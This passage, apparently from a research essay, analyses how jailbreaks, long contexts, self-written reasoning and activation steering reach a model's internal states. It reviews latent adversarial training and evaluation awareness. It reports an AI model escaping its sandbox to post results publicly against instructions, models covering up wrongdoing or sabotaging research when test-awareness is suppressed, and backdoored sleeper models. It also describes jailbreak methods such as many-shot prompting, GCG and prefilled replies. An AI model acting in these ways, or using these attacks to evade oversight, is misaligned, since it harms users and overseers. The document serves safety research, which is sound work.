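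Yu and colleagues' comparison with a random direction is also a weak test of whether the states match. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A jailbreak whose shift had a cosine of 0.2 with the ablation edit would be far above chance, but the component of the shift perpendicular to that edit would be about 98% as long as the whole shift.

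The states can differ along r too. Ablation sets the projection onto r to zero, but harmless prompts don't necessarily project to zero. If harmful requests average 6 and harmless ones average 2, a jailbreak that made a harmful request look harmless would stop at 2, while ablation would continue to 0. Yu and colleagues found in early experiments that setting the projection to zero made the model perform much worse, so they set it to the average for harmless prompts instead. This imitates a jailbreak better, but it still leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged.

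Similar behaviour does not establish that the states match. *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reports that small changes to a model's weights can break refusal without the suppression of refusal seen in prompt jailbreaks.

A direct test would run the same harmful request once with a jailbreak and once with ablation, and compare the activations at the template tokens that both runs share. It would also need a harmless prompt of the same length and style as the jailbreak, to measure how much of the difference comes from the added text. The closest existing results come from the demonstrations that Mishra and colleagues added to prompts and from Akar's suffixes for refusal, and they count against the claim that the states match.

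### Whether the two weaknesses go together

If prompts and activation edits exploited the same weakness, making a model much more vulnerable to edits should also make it easier to jailbreak. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues tested a related question in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026). They trained three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a fixed vector was added at one middle layer. The vector's length was 6% of the average length of the activations there. Adding it raised the trained models' compliance by 79.5 to 92 percentage points but left the original models' behaviour largely unchanged.

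On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, the altered Llama model was easier to jailbreak than the original, but the altered Gemma model was harder. Making the models much more vulnerable to one edit therefore didn't change their vulnerability to prompts in a consistent direction. Developers can't assume that a model that resists jailbreak prompts also resists small internal changes.

Jiang and colleagues created this weakness deliberately, and they don't claim that ordinary training would produce it. They also computed their vector by comparing the original model with a copy trained to be harmful, so it may not be the refusal direction. The weakness may still help someone who searches for prompts instead of using a fixed set. In the one model family where they tried a prompt search, it jailbroke the altered model faster than the original.

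## How long contexts and self-generated text widen the reachable set

A search over 20-token suffixes covers very few of the inputs a current model can process. Some models accept a million tokens or more. Models also generate much of their own input, because each token of a reply or a chain of reasoning becomes part of the input for the next one.

### How the set grows with length

If prompts may have up to T tokens from a vocabulary of size V, there are

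V + V² + … + V^T

of them, so allowing one more token multiplies the number by about V. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens and 10^1,000,000 prompts of 200,000 tokens. Different prompts almost surely give different states at the last position, so the number of reachable states grows at the same rate. The old states remain reachable because short prompts remain permitted.

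The new states could all fall into a few tight clusters, but some may be far from anything a short prompt produces. Suppose an attention head weights all tokens equally, the developer's 100 tokens each contribute 0, and the user's n tokens each contribute 1. The head's output is then

n / (n + 100).

With 300 user tokens the output is 0.75, and it passes 0.9 only after 900. If the model misbehaves above 0.9, a tester who stops at 300 tokens will never see it. Allowing longer prompts is like allowing larger values of x in the toy network. In this example the output never reaches 1 at any prompt length, so longer prompts don't make every value reachable.

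### Text the model writes for itself

To generate text, a transformer chooses a token, adds it to the sequence and reads the longer sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define generation as repeating this step:

sequence ← sequence + next(sequence).

The activations depend only on the tokens and their order. In Bhargava and colleagues' control-theory description, each new token comes from either the user or the model and joins the sequence in the same way. The same text in the same positions therefore produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, whoever wrote it, so generation adds no states beyond those that the set of all token sequences already produces.

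Self-generated text widens the set of states that a particular user can cause. Someone who types 20 tokens and gets a 30,000-token reply has caused states at positions that the 20 tokens alone could not fill. A chat template also puts the user's words in the user's turn, after markers that the user can't change, so pasting a reply into that turn produces a different sequence from the one in which the model wrote it. To get the exact sequence, a user of an ordinary chat window has to make the model write the reply.

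Even so, short prompts lead to few of the possible long sequences. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt has one continuation, so 20-token prompts lead to at most 10^100 of the 10^150,100 sequences of 30,020 tokens. If the software samples tokens at random without excluding unlikely ones, every continuation is possible, but most are too improbable to ever appear.

### What intermediate tokens let a model compute

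Self-written tokens can also hold results that the model couldn't have computed in one pass. Without them, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which fixed-depth circuits can solve for inputs of any length. Complexity theorists believe this class excludes some simple tasks, such as tracking the order of five cups through n swaps. A model can do this easily if it writes down the new order after each swap.

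Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of intermediate tokens.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Nothing that needs more than logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, but nothing that needs more than about n units of memory |
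| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step, and attention retrieves from earlier tokens what the machine last wrote at a given place on the tape. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual normalisation, and it doesn't show that training would produce such a network. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that a real model with 1.5 billion parameters stores intermediate values in its written reasoning, though only on two synthetic tasks.

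The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), a model that writes only dots can solve only problems in TC0, even with polynomially many dots, although the dots help on some tasks within that class.

This matters for safety because a user can cause a state without knowing what to type. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its context contains the answer to a certain long calculation. A user who doesn't know the answer can ask for it, and the model then triggers the misbehavior by writing it. A tester could do the same, but only by letting the model finish the calculation. If the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048, the model probably couldn't produce it, because nobody knows a polynomial-time method of factoring on an ordinary computer.

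*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys results showing that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of intermediate tokens is unlimited. No algorithm can then decide in general whether a run will ever produce a given token, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Real models have a maximum length, so a tester can find out whether the token appears for one prompt and one choice of random numbers by running the model to the end, but this doesn't reduce the number of prompts to test.

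### Many demonstrations

The best-known evidence that prompt length affects safety comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). Its prompts contained many invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by a new request. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 consistently produced harmful replies. The rate of such replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

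These prompts exploit the fact that a model's activations are exactly the same whether it wrote the earlier replies itself or a user supplied them. The standard version needed programming access to the model, because chat applications such as ChatGPT didn't let users insert a false history. But when Anil and colleagues replaced the usual role markers with others, the internal representations of the substitutes came to resemble those of the real markers as the examples accumulated. So even if a template prevents a user from entering an exact sequence, the model may still reach similar states.

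The effect followed a power law. If P is the probability of a particular harmful reply after n examples, then on average

−log P = C n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting level, and α sets how fast additional examples help. If K is above zero, it sets a limit that no number of examples can overcome. With the made-up values C = 16, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one example gives the reply a probability of about one in nine million, 16 examples give 1.8%, and 256 give 37%. Thousands of tests with a single example would probably never produce the reply.

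Anil and colleagues saw the same kind of curve on tasks unrelated to safety, which suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from examples. Larger models, which learn faster from examples, had a larger α. Ordinary safety training made harmful replies less likely after short prompts but did not reduce α, so a long enough prompt could still produce them.

Later results are more encouraging. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which showed an assistant behaving well after a series of bad replies. On three of four datasets, adding examples (up to 48) no longer made the bad reply more likely. On the fourth it still did, and they estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, or four times the context window they used. The training clearly helped within that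 window, but we can't infer from this experiment what would happen in a model that accepts a million tokens.

They also found that removing the real role markers, so that an attacker had to use imitations, stopped the jailbreaks on three datasets even without fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues, using other models, had found that changing the markers left α almost unchanged. The power law may not hold for every model, since *PANDAS* (2025) found no consistent gain from more examples in models of about 8 billion parameters.

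As Mishra and colleagues' experiment with 64 examples showed, a stronger many-shot effect needn't bring the activations closer to those of a steered model.

### Drift over a conversation

A conversation can shift a model's activations without any harmful examples. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and fitted a classifier to the activations at the answer. They then asked further questions after long conversations, and measured

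margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer).

A negative margin means that the classifier, on balance, takes the false answers for the true ones.

After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, or one in which it claimed spiritual powers, the margin became negative for questions on that topic but stayed positive for general science questions. The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about the spiritual claims, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

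Lampinen and colleagues replayed these conversations, which other systems or people had written. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma instead, the result was much the same. Identical text must give identical activations, but the text in these two versions differed, so the comparison shows that the shift doesn't require the model's own way of writing. Two science fiction stories, one about a language model that becomes conscious, caused much smaller shifts. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The role that the text gives the model seems to matter more than the text's length or topic.

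They tested only a few conversations and did not establish that this direction causes the changed answers. In separate experiments, steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. So a researcher who computes a direction from short prompts can't assume it means the same thing 20 turns later.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift along a different direction. They took the average activation over replies in the model's default manner, subtracted the average over replies in which it played other characters, and called the result the Assistant Axis. They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects, between three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and other models acting as users. Activations stayed in the usual range during coding and writing help but moved well away from it during therapy-like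 conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

This kind of drift can precede harmful replies. In another test, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role in the first turn and sent a harmful request in the second. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the Assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

But reaching these states may not require a long conversation. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. A single message might therefore produce much the same state. A tester would still have trouble knowing which message to send, because the messages that caused drift arose from the earlier conversation.

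Models can also drift without a user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B moved away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

### Failures in long runs

Agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools over many steps, build up especially long contexts. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether length alone changes how often agents refuse harmful tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, including random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with the maximum padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to either about 40% or about 10% (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

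Length clearly affects refusal, but a change in refusal rates doesn't necessarily make a model more or less dangerous. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at that length, so it could no longer do the work. GPT-4.1-nano's additional refusals may have had little to do with safety, as Hadeliya and colleagues suspect.

Developers have reported similar problems in their own products. An OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, where parts of the safety training may degrade. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. Although its instructions were to post some results only on Slack, the model spent an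 hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model.

A failure that appears only in a long run doesn't necessarily come from an unusual internal state. A model with a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action at each step has a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 steps, even if nothing inside it changes. However, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It published no activation measurements, so we can't tell how far the internal states in these runs were from those in its earlier tests.

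### Reasoning without tokens

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without turning each step into a token. An ordinary model uses its final vector h at one position to choose a token, then reads that token's embedding at the next position. During reasoning, a Coconut model reads h itself at the next position, then returns to ordinary tokens to answer. Training gradually replaces the written reasoning steps with these vectors.

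A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits. The vector will almost never equal any token's embedding, so the model enters states that token sequences don't produce. The vector acts somewhat like a soft prompt, except that the model computes it and the user can't choose it freely.

These states are still reachable, because an ordinary prompt produces them in the unmodified model. The model doesn't necessarily have more reachable states, since the prompt determines the reasoning vectors. But these states may be quite different from those that token sequences produce, and an edited activation that no token sequence comes near could be close to one of them. For such a model, we would need to recheck any argument that steering is unrealistic because no text produces a matching activation.

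Supplied text can no longer replace what the model produced, because nobody can type the vector h. A user therefore can't forge the reasoning the way they can forge replies in a many-shot prompt. For the same reason, a tester who wants to recreate a state from the middle of the reasoning has to start again from the original prompt or insert the vectors directly.

Soft Thinking, one of the methods that *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) compares, stays closer to ordinary text. It feeds back a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the next input is

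0.6 e_1 + 0.4 e_2,

where e_1 and e_2 are their embeddings. When one token has all the probability, the mixture is simply that token.

### Testing beyond short prompts

For models that reason in tokens, a tester can study a long run without repeating it from the start. Feeding the run's saved tokens back into the model recreates its activations, apart from rounding. The tester can cut the record at any point, add a question, and compute the probability of a harmful reply. This is more exact than OpenAI's method of checking its new safeguards by rerunning the model in environments where it had misbehaved. OpenAI notes that randomness and differences in the reconstructed environment may prevent a rerun from repeating the misbehaviour.

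Saved runs contain only what has already happened, so testers also need to write or search for new long contexts. They have to run each model at the context lengths it will be used at, until somebody finds a rule for extrapolating from short prompts that holds across models. Extrapolation would be less work, and Anil and colleagues' power law makes it look possible, because it describes how probabilities change even while harmful replies are still too rare to see. But Ackerman and Panickssery changed the slope with modest training, and padding moved the refusal rates of two agents in opposite directions.

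A developer can also lower the limit on total context length, which removes states from the reachable set instead of testing them. Capping only the user's message does little if the model can keep writing.

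## Whether training against internal perturbations protects against inputs

Developers can't test a model on every prompt. Jermyn proposed latent adversarial training (LAT) to protect models on untested inputs by training them to behave well while an adversary changes their activations. Researchers have since used LAT on image classifiers and chat models. Their results bear on whether a model that withstands changes to its activations also withstands adversarial inputs, and whether it can be robust to such inputs without the internal robustness.

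### The algorithm

Let f be the layers below a chosen point, g the layers above it, θ the weights of both, and L the training loss. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

minimise over θ: the sum over i of max L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε.

Here y_i is the desired output for input x_i, and the adversary chooses the perturbation δ_i to make the loss as large as possible. Ordinary adversarial training has the same objective, except that the adversary adds δ_i to x_i. Each round of LAT follows the same steps as Jermyn's procedure with the Surgeon. The adversary finds δ_i by repeatedly moving it a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shrinking it back to length ε whenever it grows longer. Training then updates the weights while holding δ_i fixed.

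This version is untargeted, because the adversary only has to make the desired output less likely. On a chat model it can succeed by making the reply meaningless, which has little to do with harm. In the targeted version, the adversary pushes the model towards a particular bad output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful reply. The adversary minimises

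−log P(harmful reply) − log(1 − P(refusal)),

and the model then minimises the same expression with the two replies swapped. They also train on harmless conversations without any perturbation, to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Untargeted LAT did about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

### Which states the adversary can use

The bound ε determines which states the training covers. In the toy network with two hidden units, suppose the only training input is x = 0.5, which gives the state (0.5, 0.5). A bound of 0.3 covers the states of inputs from about 0.29 to 0.71 but misses those of the other permitted inputs. Covering every permitted input requires a bound of about 0.71, which also lets the adversary reach (1, 1) and cause a failure that no permitted input causes.

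More training inputs help, since with five of them, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a bound of 0.15 covers every permitted input and includes no failures. LAT can therefore protect a network on inputs it wasn't trained on, if their activations are close enough to those of the training inputs. Nobody has shown this for a chat model, and a jailbreak may move the activations far from those of the plain request.

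The norm used to measure δ's size also matters. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, a limit of 0.2 on each number allows perturbations with a total length of up to 12.8. A limit of 12.8 on the total length allows all of these perturbations, but it also lets the adversary change a single number by 12.8, which may be far more than any input can change it.

Perturbing the embeddings leaves all later computation intact, as a soft prompt does. Xhonneux and colleagues used targeted adversarial training of this kind in 2024, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. A perturbation near the output, by contrast, can produce the harmful words almost directly. Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 4 of 32 in a Llama model. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound. Both groups tried several values of the bound, ε, and compared the results,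 so ε doesn't measure how far real inputs move the activations.

Casper and colleagues also clip each perturbed activation to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the adversary out of irrelevant parts of the activation space. In the toy network, clipping to the range from 0 to 1 removes (1.1, 0.5) but leaves (1, 1), because it limits each value separately, regardless of which values occur together. Clipping may also remove reachable states, since an optimised image can push a unit beyond its range on natural images.

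They accept that inputs can't produce every state their adversary uses, and see this extra freedom as an advantage.

### Image classifiers that are fragile inside

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) attacked the hidden layers of image classifiers that had already undergone ordinary adversarial training. They limited the perturbation at each layer in proportion to how much adversarial images changed that layer. The classifiers made more mistakes under these attacks than under attacks on their inputs. This vulnerability generally increased with depth, then decreased in the last layers.

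A network can be stable at the input but fragile inside. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the network's two parts, f and g, have constants L_f and L_g, the whole network's constant is at most L_f × L_g. Making both parts stable therefore makes the network stable, but a network can be stable without both parts being stable. In the toy network, both constants are √2 for inputs between 0 and 1, so the bound is 2. The true constant is 0, because h1 + h2 stays at 1 for every input in that range. Changes in the two units cancel when they come from x, but editing the units separately can change the sum.

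Kumari and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers against both kinds of perturbation. The table gives percent accuracy on images altered by an attack of ten steps for the first three datasets, eight for Restricted ImageNet and 40 for MNIST.

| Dataset | More ordinary adversarial training | Random noise in a hidden layer | LAT | Accuracy on unaltered images, ordinary → LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
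| CIFAR-10 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 87.3 → 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 27.0 | 60.4 → 60.9 |
| SVHN | 54.6 | 54.7 | 60.2 | 91.9 → 91.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.5 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 91.8 → 89.9 |
| MNIST | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 98.4 → 98.4 |

Random noise made little difference, so the gains depend on perturbations chosen to do damage. But Kumari and colleagues report the best layer for each dataset and test with the same kind of attack they used in training. Both choices probably make LAT look somewhat better than it is.

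They also turned internal weaknesses into attacks on inputs by finding a damaging perturbation in a hidden layer, searching for a small change to the image that would produce a similar activation, and repeating both steps. This lowered accuracy to 90.8% on MNIST, compared with 92.5% for a direct attack with 100 steps, and did about as well as a ten-step direct attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Real images can therefore trigger some of the internal weaknesses in these classifiers. The same conversion may not be practical for text, which is much harder to search.

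### Removing backdoors without their triggers

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models from inputs that developers had not foreseen, and say they don't aim to stop attackers who can edit activations. They planted eight backdoors in a ResNet-50 image classifier, four triggered by a small patch and four by natural features. They then fine-tuned it on clean images using either ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training (LAT) or random internal perturbations, and tested it on the triggers and 18 other kinds of attack.

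LAT gave the best trade-offs between normal accuracy and robustness. Casper and colleagues measured the gain in area under the trade-off curve. LAT's gain was larger than that of ordinary adversarial training by 68% for both the other attacks and the patch backdoors, and by 1.5% for the natural-feature backdoors. On a text classifier, its advantage was only about 1% for both backdoors and attacks written by people.

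Results on Llama-2-7B-chat were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained the model to give nonsense replies to eight trigger words, then tried to remove this behaviour using one of two datasets. Latent adversarial training worked better than perturbing the embeddings on one dataset and worse on the other, with the same backdoors. In some runs, both methods, as well as random perturbations, made a backdoor stronger, so training against internal perturbations can leave a model more vulnerable to a real input.

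Targeted LAT did better in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on five language models. Each model's developers had planted a backdoor, a secret keyword that made the model give harmful answers. The training used examples of harmful text but not the keywords. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, the average score with the keyword present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with LAT. For another, the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. LAT lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

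This result is the best evidence that training on edited activations can protect against inputs missing from the training data. The keywords certainly work on the original models, so the result doesn't depend on a search for prompts. But Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that hide bad behaviour until they see a cue. Their adversary had examples of roughly the behaviour it needed to produce, and developers can't give a targeted adversary examples of hidden behaviour that nobody has thought of.

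### Jailbreaks and a later retest

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only at prompt positions. They combined this with refusal training and embedding perturbations. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
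| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone accounts for about 84% of the fall for both prefilled replies and GCG. The perturbations made the largest difference for PAIR, where refusal training alone made the model easier to jailbreak. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't train this model with embedding perturbations but without LAT, so the effects of the two can't be separated from the table. They did test embedding perturbations with and without LAT on Llama-2-7B-chat, where adding LAT improved average protection.

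A model can become robust to adversarial prompts without training on edited activations. R2D2, an earlier method, trains on suffixes found by GCG and also made Llama-2 much harder to jailbreak. LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model, so LAT's advantage here is largely that it needs less compute.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested targeted LAT on three models with seven attacks, including CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task. The attack columns show average harmfulness scores, where lower is safer, and the last column shows how often each model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

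| Model and training | GCG | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues' method | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted LAT | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues' method | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
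| Mistral-7B, original | 63.3 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, targeted LAT | 9.7 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues' method | 3.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

On Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT lowered the score by about 85% for GCG but only 14% for CodeChameleon. Three other methods, including Yu and colleagues' refusal feature training, did almost as badly against CodeChameleon. Training against internal perturbations therefore protected against some kinds of input much better than others.

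Chen and colleagues think the perturbations were too alike. A targeted adversary finds one perturbation per example, which usually makes the model comply directly, whereas jailbreaks can also work through role-play, code or another language. Their own adversary needs no harmful replies as targets. It learns many vectors at once, favouring those that push a later layer's activations far and in different directions. In one experiment, training against the 64 most dissimilar of 512 vectors protected Qwen2.5-7B as well as training against all 512.

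Chen and colleagues' method did much better against CodeChameleon than the older methods, even though they also trained on plainly worded requests. This favours their explanation over the possibility that the programming disguise stops the model recognising the request as harmful, which training on plainly worded requests wouldn't fix. However, they ran the older methods themselves on their own training data, and the developers of those methods might have tuned them better.

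The retest also found an increase in mistaken refusals that the original study had missed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after training. Their harmless requests were written by GPT-4 in a similar style to the harmful ones, and they counted refusals by matching phrases. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark designed to provoke mistaken refusals, and found that the same kind of training nearly quadrupled them. Part of LAT's apparent protection may therefore come from making the model refuse more requests in general.

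Effects on other abilities were smaller. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In the retest, its average on three other academic tests fell from 63.9% to 61.9%, and judges preferred its answers over the original model's in 46.3% of comparisons.

### A model that resists prompts but not steering

The sharpest contrast comes from Mishra and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B. After LAT, the model never complied when they forced the opening of its reply, but it still complied 91% of the time under refusal steering. It also refused every plain harmful request, while the original model complied with 3.8%.

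A model could evidently resist the forced opening without resisting this edit. The experiments with models that developers had made vulnerable to a single fixed vector suggest something similar, because those models didn't consistently become easier to jailbreak.

Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary changed activations only at the prompt positions, within fixed limits, while Mishra and colleagues steered every position, including the reply as the model wrote it. Much of the steering was therefore outside the set of perturbations used in training, so the result doesn't show that LAT failed against the kind of perturbations it trained on. A fair test of whether LAT makes a model robust to internal edits would include new edits that stay within the size and position limits used in training.

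The 91% does count against the more ambitious hypothesis that LAT removes the parts of a network responsible for harmful behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped it might, though they say their results don't confirm this. If steering still produces harmful answers, the model probably kept the ability to give them and became harder to provoke with prompts. In their experiments on making models forget dangerous knowledge, retraining on just two examples restored 59.9% of the lost performance on average with LAT, and 74.7% without it.

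The model resisted the forced opening every time, but it is still vulnerable to other attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues broke their own Llama-3-8B model 6.8% of the time using other openings and a different scoring method, and they also found working jailbreaks by hand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats security researcher Nicholas Carlini's warning that it's unclear how anyone would check that a model resists all jailbreaks, because searching over text is so hard.

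### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing comparisons don't separate the effect of the perturbations from differences in data, computation and refusal rates. A better experiment would start with one chat model containing many backdoors, whose triggers the testers know but the trainers don't. The trainers would make several versions from the same data, using no perturbations, random ones, text attacks, embedding perturbations, or LAT with different layers and bounds. They would adjust every version to refuse the same share of harmless requests, and compare the versions at the same amount of computation.

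The testers would then try the triggers and a range of jailbreaks that the trainers had not used, and find the smallest new internal edit that brings back the harmful behaviour in each version. If versions that withstand larger edits also withstand more triggers and jailbreaks, developers could use resistance to edits as a guide to resistance to inputs. If the two vary independently, developers would have to test each directly.

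The testers should also measure how far each trigger's activations lie from the nearest state the LAT adversary could use, and repeat the measurement as training changes the weights. If LAT removes only the backdoors whose trigger states lie within its bounds, its protection would depend on covering the right states, and developers could improve it by measuring how far real inputs move the activations. If LAT also removes backdoors whose trigger states lie far outside those bounds, it must be changing the model more generally, and covering every reachable state would matter less.

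## What a failure found by editing activations shows

Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test but deletes incriminating files when an evaluator edits its activations. The result has three possible explanations, although the evaluator may conclude that the model is unsafe.

The model may have a hidden tendency to misbehave, and the edit may have weakened whatever normally restrains it. The edit may instead have damaged the model, leaving it in an abnormal state where it takes any available action, whether or not it is appropriate. Or the edit may have reproduced a state that will occur in real use but that tests can't produce, in which case the model will probably delete files after release too. These explanations can overlap, since a hidden tendency harms users only if something in real use also weakens the restraint.

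Evaluators have the best reason to expect an edited state to occur in real use when they study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

### Tests that the model recognises

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

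More realistic prompts would help, but testers may be unable to write anything as convincing as what a deployed model reads. A model that works for a company may read thousands of genuine emails that refer to each other and to real events. The state those emails produce is reachable, since the model receives them in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore keep the artificial test and steer against a direction that seems to represent being tested. The edited state only needs to be close enough to the real one to cause the same behaviour, so the theorem that steered states almost surely have no exact preimage does not rule out this method.

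An imaginary model shows how this can go right or wrong. It misbehaves when its awareness of being tested and its caution add up to less than 4. Its awareness is 3 in the test and 0 in real use.

| Model's caution | Test | Real use | Edit removes 3 awareness | Edit removes 3 awareness and 2 caution | Edit removes 1 awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | behaves | misbehaves | misbehaves | misbehaves | behaves |
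| 5 | behaves | behaves | behaves | misbehaves | behaves |

An edit that removes all of a model's awareness of being tested, and nothing else, correctly predicts how both models behave in real use. An edit that also removes caution produces a false alarm about the more cautious model, and an edit that is too weak fails to reveal the danger in the other.

Measurements on a real model support the idea that tests and real use produce different internal states. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words to look for signs of evaluation awareness. These signs appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, where another model sets up scenarios and probes for misbehaviour. In most of those turns, the model didn't mention being tested. The signs appeared in seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, or about 0.3%.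 Coding sessions usually have lower stakes than audits, so part of the difference may come from the subject matter. Anthropic notes that real high-stakes work might also make the model suspect a test.

The same measurements suggest that audits already reach many states without evaluation awareness, since 83% of audit turns showed no sign of it and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that produced the most unspoken awareness and the others. This is some evidence against a large effect of unspoken awareness on the scores, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

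### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports experiments with 14 vectors. Ten were latents from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short texts. For example, Anthropic took the difference between the activations at the last tokens of two texts, one describing the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation and the other describing it as talking with a user.

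Anthropic steered against each vector at every token position. It tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect without seriously degrading the text, and excluded garbled replies. In two of the tests, the model could cover up wrongdoing or sabotage research, and a third test involved financial crimes.

| Test | Replies that mention a test, no edit | Misaligned actions, no edit | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed |
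|---|---|---|---|
| Covering up wrongdoing (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

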